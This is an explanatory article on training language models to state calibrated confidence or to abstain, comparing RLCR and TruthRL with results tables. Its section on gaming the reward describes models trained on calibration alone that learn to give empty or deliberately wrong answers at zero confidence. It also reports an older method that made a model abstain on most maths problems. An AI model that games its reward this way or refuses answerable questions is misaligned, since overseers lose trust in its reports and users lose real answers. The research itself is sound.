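Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many questions, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, just as scoring by the share of correct answers does.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

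reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one loses 1. At a confidence of 0.5, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best to state its real chance of being right, *p*. Its expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

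They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the information it needed. The model wrote out its reasoning and answer, discussed what might be wrong with the answer, and then stated its confidence. The table compares the model before training, after training with the usual reward, and after RLCR. The last two columns are averages over six other benchmarks.

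| Qwen2.5-7B | Share correct | Brier score | Calibration error | Share correct, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model's share of correct answers was about one percentage point lower after training with RLCR than with the usual reward, but its calibration error was less than a tenth as large. After training with the usual reward, the model's stated confidence was almost always near 100%. That confidence had an AUC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

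A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always stated a confidence of 62.1 per cent would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR had a better Brier score, 0.21, and an AUC of 0.69, but much of its improvement came from no longer stating near-certainty for every answer, rather than from giving lower confidence to the answers that were wrong.

Calibration also transferred only partly to other tests. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question several times. A single benchmark can also be misleading. The model trained with the usual reward looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it gave 85 to 100 per cent confidence everywhere and was right about 90 per cent of the time on that test.

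In mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the usual reward, while the share of correct answers was nearly the same. Among other models tested on HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Asking a model to discuss its uncertainty can't explain most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained with the usual reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the discussion.

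### How a model can game the reward

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, a model that had started out answering well soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This gave it a perfect Brier score and no right answers.

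Applying the reward only to the discussion and the stated confidence can prevent deliberate mistakes, because training then does not act on the answer itself. With this change, 62.0 per cent of answers were correct and the calibration error was 0.08. RLCR avoids the problem by rewarding correct answers as well. A deliberate mistake with a confidence of 0 earns 0, while an honest attempt with a probability *p* of being right, and a stated confidence of *p*, earns *p*² on average, which is more than 0 if there is any chance of success.

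The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding 1 point for a right answer isn't enough to protect it. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65. A model that is 60 per cent sure would therefore score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. A larger reward for right answers would lower this threshold but not remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough reward does remove it for any proper score whose penalties are bounded.

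They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply −1, which was never right. The model replied −1 with a confidence of 0 almost every time when trained with the logarithmic score, but when trained with the Brier score it made real predictions and was right 34.4 per cent of the time.

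On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. It answered 59.5 per cent of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. A model trained on a reward that can be exploited therefore won't necessarily learn to exploit it, though Damani and colleagues think this may depend on the questions and on the size of the model.

### Training models to abstain

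*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which gives a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is a net score with L = 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure.

During training, the model produces several responses to the same question, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. If one response abstains and another is wrong, giving both −1 doesn't train the model to prefer either. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the average and the error below it, so the model learns to abstain. When right answers outnumber wrong ones in the group, the average is above the 0 that an abstention earns, so training discourages abstention. The model doesn't need to state its confidence, because the group's average already reflects how often it is right.

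Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to help it answer. They also tried a reward that treats abstentions as errors and versions of the three-way reward that give −0.5 or 0.5 for abstaining. The net scores for L = 3 are calculated here from the published results. All figures are per 100 questions.

| Training reward | Right | Unanswered | Wrong | Net score, L = 1 | Net score, L = 3 |
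|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| Abstentions count as errors | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 for abstaining | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 for abstaining | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Training with the three-way reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones than training that counted abstentions as errors. That is an improvement whenever L is above about 0.18. On questions that almost no version of the model could answer, the version trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while versions trained only to be right answered nearly all of them wrongly.

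The best reward for abstaining depends on L, the penalty for an error. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gives the highest score at L = 1, but that is the penalty to which a reward of 0 corresponds. A reward of 0.5 corresponds to L = 3, and the model trained with it does best at that penalty. Developers should therefore decide how bad an error is before training.

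To check whether the model had become cautious about every kind of question, Wei, Yang and colleagues gave it school-level mathematics problems after training it only on factual questions. It got 84.6 per cent right and abstained on 2.7 per cent. An older method samples 256 answers to each training question and teaches the model to say "I don't know" if all of them are wrong. After this training, the model abstained on 91.3 per cent of the mathematics problems.

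One problem with that method is that it sorts questions into known and unknown only once, before training. It counts a question as known if even one of 256 answers is right. Adding the same labels to the three-way reward didn't help either. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest this is because what a model knows changes as it learns.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the yes/no label with a graded score. A model answers each question several times, and another model compares the answers with the correct one. The knowledge score is the share that are right, so three right answers out of five give 0.6. This score determines how much weight each question gets when the model learns to answer or to say "I don't know". The score is more informative than a yes/no label, but it still describes the model as it was before that training.

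Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a reward that gave 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which again puts the threshold for answering at 50 per cent. On HotpotQA, both methods gave 62.1 per cent correct answers, but the calibration error was 0.31 with the abstention reward and 0.03 with RLCR.

The comparison is tilted towards RLCR, because the other model had not been trained to state a confidence and was instructed not to abstain in the test. But it also reflects a limitation of rewarding abstention. The model only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above 50 per cent, so it gains no reward for distinguishing 55 per cent from 95. If a hospital later wants answers only when the model is 95 per cent sure, the developer will have to train it again. If the model states a confidence, the hospital can set its own threshold, provided that the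 model's calibration holds for medical questions.
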